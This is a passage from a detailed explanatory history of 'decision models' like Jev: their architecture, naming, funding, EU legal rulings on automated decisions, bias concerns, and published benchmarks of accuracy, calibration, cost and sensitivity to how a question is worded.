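Most open copies of Jev don't use an encoder. *What Can't Jev Decide?* compared Jev with 23 open configurations, most of them Alibaba's Qwen language models that developers had fine-tuned on decisions. Five were plain Qwen models. For these, the researchers read the next-token probabilities of lettered options, which doesn't require adding any parts to the model.

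Kev, one of the earliest copies, replaces the letters with a scoring head. *SecJev* (2026), which adapts Kev to computer security, gives the formulas. The input for a question consists of the state, the question, the options with a marker after each, and a final decision marker. Qwen is a *decoder*, a transformer that reads from left to right, so the vector at the decision marker can draw on everything before it. Kev shortens that vector and the vector at the end of each option to 256 numbers, using weights learned in training, and compares them:

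$$z_k = \frac{d \cdot o_k}{\sqrt{256}}$$

Here d is the shortened vector for the decision and o_k the one for option k. A softmax over the z_k gives the probabilities. A toy version with four numbers per vector, where the divisor is √4 = 2, can reproduce the scores from the Laya example. Let d be (2, 1, 0, 1):

| Option | Vector | Dot product with d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |
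| technical | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| account | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| other | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2 | −1 |

As in Laya, the same learned weights serve every option, so new options need no retraining.

The choice between an encoder and a decoder affects both how much computation the model needs and what it can take into account. A decoder can store its intermediate results for the state in a key-value cache and reuse them for each question. Suppose the state is an incident report of 2,000 tokens and there are ten questions of 50 tokens each. Without the cache, the model processes 10 × 2,050 = 20,500 tokens. With the cache, it processes 2,000 + 10 × 50 = 2,500. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes that this saving applies when the model is in use, and that training still requires processing every copy of the state.

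An encoder can't reuse results in this way, because its vectors for the state depend on the question. But this dependence lets the encoder use a question about refunds when it processes "charged twice" in the state. A decoder that reads the state first has to compute vectors that work for any question. Developers can put the question before the state in a decoder's input, but then they lose the shared cache.

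Because Kev processes text from left to right, its vector for the first option can't include information from the second, although the decision marker comes after both. In Laya, the vector for each option can include information from all the others.

The open projects also differ in how well they isolate questions from each other. One design described in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* puts all the questions in the prompt as one form with lettered options, and ends the prompt with the name of the field to fill in. Adding a question about refunds could then change the answer about urgency. Most of the open designs give each question its own prompt, which is closer to what TypeSafe promises for Jev.

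The open Decision 2.0 models are also larger than Laya. They range from 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights, so the largest is more than sixty times Laya's size. A larger pretrained network contains more information about what words like "chargeback" mean, which matters most when a developer supplies no labelled examples.

### Can a decision model hallucinate?

Almeida's announcement says Jev "can't hallucinate", and Mukkunnoth (2026) makes the same claim for Laya in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*. The argument is that these models write no text, so they can't make any up.

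Part of this is true by construction. *JevBench* defines a decision model as a function that returns, for every question, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each permitted answer. A softmax over the options always produces such a list, whatever the scores are. A language model that writes its answer might reply "Billing team, I think" where the software requires `billing`, or invent a refund policy. Jev can do neither, but comparing the next-token probabilities of a few lettered options gives the same guarantee with any language model, so the protection comes from the output format. Maier likewise calls "zero hallucinations" a description of the format more than a safety property.

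The guarantee covers only the type of the answer, so the answer can still be wrong. If the refund ticket comes back as `technical` with a probability of 0.95, the software receives a valid answer and sends the customer to the wrong team. Maier cites a public benchmark in which Jev had to sort texts into six emotions and gave the correct emotion a probability of zero in 16% of cases.

Mukkunnoth tested the English version of Laya on requests in 51 languages, with 20 options each. On 100 requests in Khmer it got none right, with an average confidence of 0.952. In Hebrew it got 6% right, with an average confidence of 0.964. English ModernBERT breaks unfamiliar scripts into fragments that carry almost no meaning for it, and the softmax turned the resulting scores into a confident choice. Average confidence was at least 0.885 in every language, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of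 these errors. Mukkunnoth's remedy is a separate program that checks the script before Laya runs and picks the multilingual version if necessary.

A `choice` question can also force a wrong answer when the right one isn't on the list. Suppose a customer asks when a branch opens on Saturday, and the options are only `billing`, `technical` and `account`. The scores might be −3.0, −3.5 and −4.0, all very low. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it returns 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, exactly as it would for 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The software therefore receives probabilities that mildly favor billing, with no sign that all the options are wrong. If the developer adds `other` and it scores 1.0 while the rest stay the same, its probability is 0.97. A `noul` question that asks whether the message concerns billing would also help, since it allows "no" as an answer.

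## How the name "decision model" spread, and what it claims

Several companies released rivals to Jev within weeks, and by October 2026 the usual name for the whole group was "decision model". Analysts, lenders and software engineers already used the phrase in other senses, all of which include the rule that turns information into an action. With Jev, that rule is in the surrounding software.

### Decision models before Jev

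Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave the field of decision analysis its name in 1966. In this field, a decision model lists the possible actions, the uncertain events with their probabilities, and the value of each outcome to the decision-maker. The analyst calculates which action has the highest expected value, much as Wald had proposed. In 1972 Howard and two colleagues used such a model to study whether the US government should seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken their winds. They estimated the probabilities of different wind speeds with and without seeding, and the property damage at each speed. They also added a cost for the blame and lawsuits the government would face if a seeded storm grew stronger.

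In operations research, the mathematics of planning, a "decision model" is a model whose output is a plan, such as which crew should fly which plane. In lending, the phrase usually means a credit score together with the rules for using it. The lender sets a cut-off for automatic approval, adds rules such as refusing anyone under 18, and has an employee review borderline applicants.

Business software even has a formal standard called Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which the Object Management Group, an industry body, published in 2015. It lets a company write its rules in a form that managers can read and computers can run, often as a table. A bank's table for refunds might look like this:

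| Customer wants a refund | Bank charged twice | Amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | up to £100 | refund at once |
| yes | yes | over £100 | send to a clerk |
| yes | no | any | send to a clerk |
| no | any | any | do nothing |

An auditor can see which row applied to any customer. Jev could help fill in the first column, once somebody set a threshold for turning its probability into "yes" or "no". The next two columns come from the bank's payment records, and a manager has to write the last one.

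### A new name in September 2026

Almeida introduced Jev as a "System One Model" in an announcement dated 14 September 2026, although AI Engineer dates the release to 15 September and Maier to 16 September. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2.

A week later the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, agreed with the designer Maggie Appleton that "decision models" was a better name. He thought it made clear where to use Jev, such as for spam detection, suggesting labels, prioritisation and ranking. He also called these classification tasks, so "classifier" would have made the uses just as clear.

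Cloudflare and Amazon both started using the term on 1 October. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two "open-source decision models" and a service for fine-tuning them on a developer's own data. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) presented Amazon's model as a small one for experiments and local development. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also uses the term "decision models" in its guide to them.

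OpenAI announced its version, the Decisions API, at its developer conference at the end of September and made it available a week later. Willison (2026), in *Release*, then described it as "Jev-style" because it supports the same three types of question. TypeSafe calls its yes-or-no question a "noul", after the Bernoulli distribution for a single yes-or-no event, while OpenAI calls its version a "predicate". OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as one for "questions with bounded answers". Microsoft came next. Its engineering vice-president, Achint Srivastava (2026), called decision models "an important new category in AI" in *Microsoft-Decision-1*.

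| Release in 2026 | Company | Product | Built from | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-September | TypeSafe | Jev | not disclosed | $0.042 |
| 1 October | Cloudflare | Clef | Alibaba's Qwen | free to download |
| early October | OpenAI | Decisions API (beta) | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 |
| 9 October | Microsoft | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Alibaba's Qwen | $0.042 |
| 23 November | Amazon | Strands Decider v2 | Google's Gemma 4 | free to download |

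TypeSafe's name, "system one", is still used alongside the newer "decision model". Cloudflare's Hugging Face page for its model, *clef*, has the tags "systemone" and "classification". Amazon's cloud division calls the newest versions of Strands Decider "system one" models, according to Faisal's *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (2026). The products are also no longer limited to text. OpenAI's API accepts images, and Clef accepts images and video, as Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026) reports.

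### Money and users

TypeSafe had raised $40 million by the time it launched Jev, according to Maier. The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* then reported that the company was talking to investors about $1 billion or more. On 9 October, TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) announced in a footnote that the company had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round.

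The same post, aimed at potential customers and recruits, says that a third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, "are getting their Jev on". That could mean anything from a company-wide contract to one engineer with a trial account. *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, adds more of the company's own figures: over a million users within days, trillions of tokens a day and a staff of about 20. Almeida said that Jev was already profitable after operating costs. TypeSafe named no customers and gave no revenue figure.

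At its launch price, Jev charges $42,000 per trillion input tokens and nothing for output. If customers sent five trillion input tokens a day and all paid that price, TypeSafe would earn about $77 million a year, roughly a hundredth of its valuation. Almeida expects prices to fall, so the investors must be counting on enormous growth or on products that don't exist yet.

Routers, which pass developers' requests on to many different models, can count use across vendors. This makes their figures more informative than TypeSafe's, though routers also earn money from the traffic. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that decision models received more than a quarter of the requests on Vercel's router in October. OpenRouter, a similar service, counted more than 1.5 billion queries answered by TypeSafe's models in one week of November.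 Decision models' share of spending may be much smaller than their share of requests, because a 500-token request to Jev costs about two thousandths of a cent, while a request to a large model that writes long answers can cost thousands of times as much.

*Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* (Kerner, 2026) lists the data software sellers Databricks, Snowflake, MotherDuck and Astronomer among the firms that have added support for decision models or published instructions for using them. *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (Strands Agents, 2026) describes how two engineers replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a decision model in one of the world's largest internal ticketing systems, and Faisal puts the saving in labelling costs at 98%. Strands Agents is Amazon's own project, so the post is also an advertisement, and the saving is measured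 against a large language model, which was already an expensive way to label tickets.

### New class or old classifier

Almeida calls System One models "a new class of frontier models". The main support for this claim is a table in the announcement comparing Jev with large language models on training, output, speed and price. Almeida also argues that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time can't automate it unless it indicates which cases are in the other 5%.

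These are real differences from chat models, but the table has no column for classifiers. Nearly every contrast in it would still hold if Jev's column described a 2018 BERT model with a classification head, which also read raw text, returned a probability for each preset answer in one pass, and was trained with a proper scoring rule. A family tree on TypeSafe AI's homepage labels "berts" as "low intelligence" and places Jev's training method beside those of chat and reasoning models. TypeSafe's objection to older classifiers is therefore that they perform worse, not that they are a different kind of model from Jev.

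Maier says that Laya, the open model that copies Jev's format, is a classifier, and that a very fast classifier was exactly what people needed for many practical problems. He calls Jev a real product with real trade-offs and says its launch copy was exaggerated. In his title, he announces the return of the "discriminative" model. Statisticians use this term for a model that estimates the probability of a class directly instead of learning to produce the data.

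Raschka first said that classifiers used to be his main work and that he could easily build Jev himself, but within two weeks he said it worked better than he had thought. He still calls Jev "essentially a text classifier", but not "just" one. On a narrow, well-defined problem, he expects a task-specific classifier to be at least as accurate, fast and cheap. A large language model can answer the same questions and do much more. Jev is far more general than a task-specific classifier, and much faster and cheaper than a large language model.

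The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a class of model, since all three accept that Jev sorts inputs into preset answers. If a class is defined by its mathematics, nothing separates Jev from earlier classifiers that took class names as input. If it is defined by what a developer can do with the model, Raschka's "not just" seems right. An example from Kerner's article helps show the difference. MotherDuck reported that Jev sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with 89% accuracy, in 40 seconds and for 50 cents, while an OpenAI language model got 88% in nearly 32 minutes for $37.58. In 2016 fastText, little more than a weighted sum, had scored 92.5% on a four-topic news dataset. But fastText had to be trained on 120,000 labelled articles, whereas Jev needed only the four topic names.

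MotherDuck, which sells access to Jev, chose the comparison. Stephanie Walter, an analyst at HyperFRAME Research, told Kerner that companies should compare decision models with traditional machine learning and hand-written rules as well as with expensive language models, and should count the effort of maintaining each option.

How quickly competitors appeared weakens the strongest version of TypeSafe's claim. Technopolis News reports that one Amazon engineer built a decision model in a weekend, and most of the big rivals are existing language models with some further training. Sqwish, a British startup with two founders, realised after Jev's release that it could reuse the design of its small language models. It named the result "kettei fat" (*kettei* is Japanese for "decision"). Almeida told the outlet that the hardest part of building Jev was calibrating its judgement with carefully adjusted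 synthetic (computer-generated) data. If so, rivals can quickly copy the form of a decision model and still fall short of Jev's quality.

### Who had the idea first

Laya came out on 18 September, and within a day its announcement had more than 1,200 points and about 300 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Maier reports that most of the comments argued about who had the idea first. Mukkunnoth, Laya's developer, titled his own account *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*. "Non-autoregressive" means that the model doesn't produce its output token by token. TypeSafe says it worked in secret for two years before its launch, so the two announcement dates don't show who started earlier.

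Neither of them was first to use the main ideas. Researchers were classifying texts by the names of the classes in 2008, and by sentences describing the classes in 2019. Maier traces the training objective to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, and considers its use in a commercial service sensible engineering. RLCR, from MIT, had already put a Brier score into a reward for language models in 2025. TypeSafe has a better claim to being first to combine three types of question in one request, a probability with every answer, and a price low enough for constant use. OpenAI and Laya reproduced the three question types.

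### When a probability becomes a decision

In Wald's and Howard's theories, choosing an action requires knowing how bad each possible mistake would be. A request to Jev lists the options but doesn't include this information. Jev answers a `choice` question by naming the most probable option, and software can act on that answer, but the most probable option is only sure to be the best choice when all mistakes are equally bad.

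The vendors' own examples leave decisions to ordinary code or human reviewers. AI Engineer describes a refund system demonstrated by TypeSafe's Allie Laabs, in which Jev estimated whether the customer was asking for a refund, and ordinary code checked eligibility and applied the refund limit. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Biswaroop Palit of the file-storage company Box describes using OpenAI's service to send documents to the right next step, while cases with lower confidence go to human reviewers. Box had tested this on only 30 insurance certificates.

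A noul is a number between 0 and 1, and a developer has to choose the point at which the software treats it as true. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, recommends that companies set such thresholds explicitly and keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, incorrectly describes a noul as a value that is either true or false.

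"Probability model" would thus have been a more exact name. But a probability can settle a matter before anyone considers it if people rely on it heavily, and European law takes this into account.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

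The dispute was about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the probability that someone will repay can itself be an automated decision, if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer a contract. The judges wanted to prevent a situation where SCHUFA could keep its method secret by saying that only the lender made a decision, while the lender couldn't explain a method it didn't know.

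Automated decisions of this kind remain lawful when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, such as the right to contest the outcome.

A bank that refused a loan whenever Jev's estimated probability of default was above 0.2 would probably be making automated decisions under Article 22, even if an employee clicked "confirm" each time without looking. The duties would probably fall mainly on the bank rather than on TypeSafe, because the bank supplies the data, writes the question and sets the threshold. SCHUFA, by contrast, kept its own records about people and applied its own formula to them. Article 22 is unlikely to matter when software merely sends a refund request to the wrong desk.

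The same court later ruled on explanations, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data to reach its result. The judges suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but held that handing over a complicated formula would not be. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it has to submit the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

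### Missing explanations and hidden bias

A bank can fully explain a score from the two-word refund model at the beginning of this history, because "refund" added 1.2 and "charged" added 0.8. Willison is uncomfortable that Jev's decisions are so much harder to explain. He already considers language models black boxes, because the reasons they give for an answer may not be the real ones. Jev gives no reasons. If it marks a message as spam, the developer can't see which part of the message was responsible.

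The number could also hide prejudice that the model picked up in training, and Willison hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants. As an experiment, he had it answer the yes-or-no question "Good city?" for every city in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cupertino, the wealthy city where Apple has its headquarters, ranked highest, and East Palo Alto, a much poorer city where most residents are Hispanic or Black, ranked lowest.

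One ranking can't show why Jev put the cities in this order. It might reflect crime figures, house prices, or the way people write about the residents. The question is also much vaguer than those TypeSafe recommends, but a recruiter could easily ask "Good candidate?" Jev's probabilities are harder to check when the question is vague. A bank can check them against whether customers turned out to want refunds, but no later event can settle whether a city is good.

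Rao agrees that decision models leave no record of their reasoning. When he asked a language model whether it would rain today, it worked through what information it needed before making a prediction, while a decision model returned only a value. He tells developers to do the reasoning beforehand by putting all the relevant facts into the request, which makes the answers better informed but doesn't explain them. Rao also thinks a language model's written reasoning makes it explainable, but Willison's doubts about such reasons apply to that claim.

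TypeSafe's advice to ask several narrow questions and combine the answers in a formula helps more, because anyone can read the formula. An applicant could learn that a low answer on "relevant experience" lowered the total, but not why Jev gave that answer.

Willison suggests experimenting to address the problem, because hundreds or thousands of trial requests to Jev cost only a few cents. An application with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible versions. Running them all through Jev at 1,000 tokens each costs about four cents, and the results show which facts would have changed the outcome for that applicant. This is close to the kind of explanation the EU court described in 2025. An employer can also uncover some bias by swapping typically male and typically female names on 1,000 applications and comparing the scores. This method finds only the kinds of bias that somebody thinks to test,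 and an applicant's school, postcode or hobbies can reveal much the same things as a name.

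## How decision models perform, and what their users must still supply

Swapping the names on job applications can reveal bias, but measuring Jev's accuracy requires comparing its answers with correct ones. TypeSafe's launch tests instead measured its agreement with GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, as the developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*. In later tests by researchers and customers, Jev's results depended heavily on the task and the wording of the question.

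### Accuracy without labelled examples

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. They wrote one question template per dataset and tried it on 20 examples before fixing its wording. They sent the same requests to two ordinary language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 27.8 billion weights and Google's smaller Gemma 4 E4B, and read the next-token probabilities of the answer options. The table gives accuracy on seven of the datasets.

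| Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Requests to an assistant, 150 classes and "none" | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| News topics, 4 classes | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Bank messages (BANKING77), 77 classes | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another, 3 classes | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Sentiment of financial news, 3 classes | 73.0% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
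| Emotions, 6 classes | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, but only 11 of its leads were clearly larger than chance could explain. On BANKING77, Jev scored 79.7% without any labels, far better than GLiClass, but Casanueva and colleagues reached 85.2% in 2020 with ten labelled messages per class.

Some of Jev's scores may overstate its ability. It got 96.0% of the college mathematics questions right in MMLU, a well-known set of English exam questions, although it writes no intermediate steps. On a similar set of Chinese exams, it got 59.6% in high-school mathematics. Jev did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects than on the rest, whereas Qwen and Gemma both did worse. Deußer and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that Jev saw the questions in training. It still got 94.3% on these subjects when the answer options were reordered,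 so it hadn't simply memorised the positions of the right answers. Its other results on old public datasets deserve some suspicion too.

Open models have caught up with Jev on at least one test. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports 79.2% for its own 27-billion-weight model on 10,938 questions, and 78.4% for Jev.

Maier quotes Laya's published figures and public tests of Jev from the first days after its launch. The middle column of the table adds the results from Deußer and colleagues.

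| | Jev, early tests | Jev, 37-dataset test | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 0.910 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Emotions, accuracy | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.595 |
| Bank messages, accuracy | 0.870 (72 classes) | 0.797 (77 classes) | 0.425 |
| Calibration error | 0.246 | 0.028 | 0.081 |

Laya's developer had no access to Jev, so the table combines separate runs by different people. The calibration errors also come from different sets of questions, and Laya's was measured after temperature scaling. The table therefore can't show which model is better overall, though it does show that two tests of Jev can differ by ten points on the same emotion dataset.

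In the early tests, Jev also had a Brier score of 0.846 on the emotions. With several classes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each class's predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Giving each of the six emotions a probability of one in six would score 0.833. Jev did slightly worse than this, even though it named the right emotion about half the time, because it was so confident when it was wrong.

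*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev and Laya on the same questions, which neither could have seen before. A program writes support tickets, emails and log records from templates, and works out the right answers from stated rules. For example, a ticket's priority is the urgency of the problem, plus 1 if the customer is angry, plus 1 if the customer is a large company. A request to change an email address has an urgency of 1, so if it comes from an angry customer that is a large company, its priority is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The table shows the accuracy of Jev, the English version of Laya and the largest Kev model in the test.

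| Question | Jev | Laya | Kev, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team owns a faulty system, from a lookup table | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Which clause of a policy a request violates | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| How serious the violation is | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Ticket priority, in four languages other than English | 0.92–0.99 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.53–0.60 |

Jev was far more accurate than Laya on these items. The templates are much tidier than real messages, so the high scores probably wouldn't carry over to a bank's inbox.

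### How many labels it takes to beat Jev

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many labelled examples a trained classifier needs to overtake Jev. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on increasing shares of five datasets. They also adapted a Qwen model with four billion weights using QLoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. They scored the models by F1, averaged over the classes.

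| Dataset | Jev, no labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed to beat Jev | Labels Qwen needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 3 classes | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment, 3 classes | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types, 6 classes | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home assistant requests, 64 classes | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
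| Assistant requests, 150 classes | 0.978 | 0.980 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500, and only just |

Jev did worst on hate speech, where even a logistic regression on word counts scored 0.645. People draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places, so a model can't learn where these labellers drew it without examples they labelled. For the assistant requests, a class name such as "book a flight" already makes the meaning clear, and training on 15,000 examples gave hardly better results than using the class names alone.

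On the 64-class and 150-class datasets, each model chose from 18 to 22 options that always included the right one, so all the scores there are higher than they would be with the full list. The label counts also leave out the validation examples, between 498 and 2,994 per dataset, that Iqbal and colleagues used to pick the best version of each classifier. A company with only 250 labels in total would probably do a little worse. Without those extra labels, the Qwen model no longer beat Jev on the 150-class dataset.

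### Whether the probabilities are right

Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's `choice` probabilities were well calibrated overall, with a calibration error of 0.028 pooled over 279,925 answers, compared with 0.063 for Qwen. But Jev's error ranged from 0.003 on identifying languages to 0.279 on emotions, and was highest where accuracy was low. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that a language model's plain output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's, so which is better calibrated also depends on the questions.

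*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a test much closer to what a customer would do. Jev classified 79.5% of the BANKING77 messages correctly, with an average confidence of 88.1%. The 41% of answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

Other tests found the opposite error, with probabilities that were not extreme enough. Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das that found this in Jev's probabilities on police reports of car crashes in Texas. Sharma and colleagues found the same on their tickets and emails, and showed how badly it can affect decisions. They assumed that missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 1/21, or 0.048. Jev separated phishing from legitimate mail well, but it gave nearly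 all the legitimate emails a probability above 0.048. The rule therefore flagged 498 of the 500 emails, though only about half of those were phishing. Using Jev's most probable answer would have been much better here.

Jev also tends to give one answer a high probability when the question has no knowable answer. Islam quotes a test that asked Jev 400 times which face a fair die would show. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. Sharma and colleagues removed the line stating the customer's tier from their tickets, which left two priority levels equally plausible. Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 89%, while the Kev models divided their probability between the two.

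### Price and speed

TypeSafe claims, based on its own tests, that Jev is 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than large language models. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports the company's figure of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev's response time.

Other people's measurements agree with that figure and with the list price. Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for all their main requests, or about 2.6 cents per thousand, and waited 0.36 seconds on average. For paddo, Jev checked 9,081 uncertain product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. In one early test that Maier quotes, the median delay was 264 to 276 milliseconds whether the question had two options or 255. Jev rejected requests with 256 options, one more than its documented limit.

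The speed and cost multiples depend on which model Jev is compared with. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) compared it with six language models. Jev's median response took 0.44 to 0.48 seconds and theirs took 0.53 to 2.21 seconds, so Jev was up to five times faster. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the language models, so the cheapest language model could cost less than Jev.

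Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) scored 21 systems on 534 decisions on 20 September. These are six of them, and higher scores are better:

| Model | "Intelligence" | Calibration | Price per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 97 | 90 | $0.242 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | $0.594 |
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | $0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | $0.264 |
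| Unmodified Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 86 | 73 | about $0.022 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | about $0.003 |

Jev came first in the overall ranking because speed and cost made up half of the score. The best language models scored higher on answers and probabilities alone, but cost six to fifteen times as much. Islam quotes a similar result from Ibrahim and Zaki, who compared Jev with language models on annotating texts. The best language model for each task beat Jev on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of F1, and cost 44 times as much. This comparison slightly favors the language models, because nobody knows in advance which one will be best at a task.

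At these prices, a company that classifies 100,000 messages a month would pay about $4 for Jev and $24 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If a wrong answer costs even a few cents, the difference hardly matters at this volume, but it does at 100 million messages a month, where it grows to about $20,000.

### Known weak spots

TypeSafe lists arithmetic and numerical precision among Jev's weaknesses and advises developers to do arithmetic in code. Deußer and colleagues accordingly left tasks heavy on numbers and dates out of one of their test sets, so their averages don't include such tasks. Code also works for counting and dates. If a bank refunds only charges from the last 60 days, its software should calculate how many days ago the charge was made and put that number in the request.

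Jev also does worse in languages with little text online. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly in English and more than 90% in most of the others, but fewer than 70% in ten. Its lowest score was 37.4%, in Nigerian Fulfulde, and guessing would give 25%.

Jev is also weaker when it has to verify something or work through several steps. Its ratings of how helpful chatbot replies were had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's ratings, compared with 0.89 when it rated how similar two sentences were. It flagged void clauses in German consumer contracts with an F1 of 0.20. When Deußer and colleagues had it choose every action in text-based household tasks, it completed 35% of them, compared with 54.5% for Qwen. Jev often repeated an action right after that action had no effect.

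Finally, Jev sometimes gives the correct class a probability of exactly 0, as it did for 6.2% of the messages in Islam's test. Iqbal and colleagues noticed that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a 0 can mean anything below 0.5%. This rounding is harmless for sorting messages, but a bank that wants to review every payment with a fraud probability above 0.2% can't do so with these numbers.

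### Wording the question

A developer who uses Jev has to write the question but doesn't have to supply training examples. Small changes to the question can matter more than the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues restated their rule for ticket priority in several equivalent ways, and Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points. Changing the phishing question to "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" lowered its accuracy by 23 points. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) tested eight decision models on three tasks and found that the best were close in accuracy but differed in sensitivity to wording.

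The names of the options matter too. Deußer and colleagues first numbered the options of exam questions, but switched to letters after the label "36" happened to match the answer to "which element has atomic number 36".

Developers should also test whether the model uses an option such as `other`. Jev identified 77.6% of the assistant requests that belonged to none of the 150 classes, but on the tickets of Sharma and colleagues it chose "none of the above" only about half the time when it should have. In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, Zinner (2026) left the right answer out of simple questions, and four newer models, from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Perplexity, chose "none of these" every time. But when Cloudflare's Clef also had to distinguish a missing answer from missing information, it recognised a missing answer in only 4 of 12 cases.

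A developer can choose between wordings by writing several and testing them all on labelled messages. The test costs a few cents, but the developer needs the labels.

### Labelling a test set

Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, notes that a company's records may already contain labels, such as which team resolved each support ticket. He recommends checking that these labels answer the same question the model will get, and that they are correct. For the bank, a record of refunds paid would fail the first check, because some customers ask for a refund and don't get one.

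How many labels are enough? Suppose the bank wants to know Jev's recall, the share of real refund requests that it finds. It expects about 80% and wants the estimate to be within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p\,(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Here p is the expected recall, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a bell curve. Only real refund requests count towards the 246, since recall doesn't involve the other messages. If one message in twenty is a refund request, the bank has to label about 4,900 random messages to find that many. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 27 hours. Fraud is much rarer among the card payments from the first section, so finding 246 frauds would mean checking about 142,000 payments.

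Precision takes less work to measure, because the bank needs only messages that Jev has flagged. For a precision near 80%, the same formula gives a sample of 246 flagged messages.

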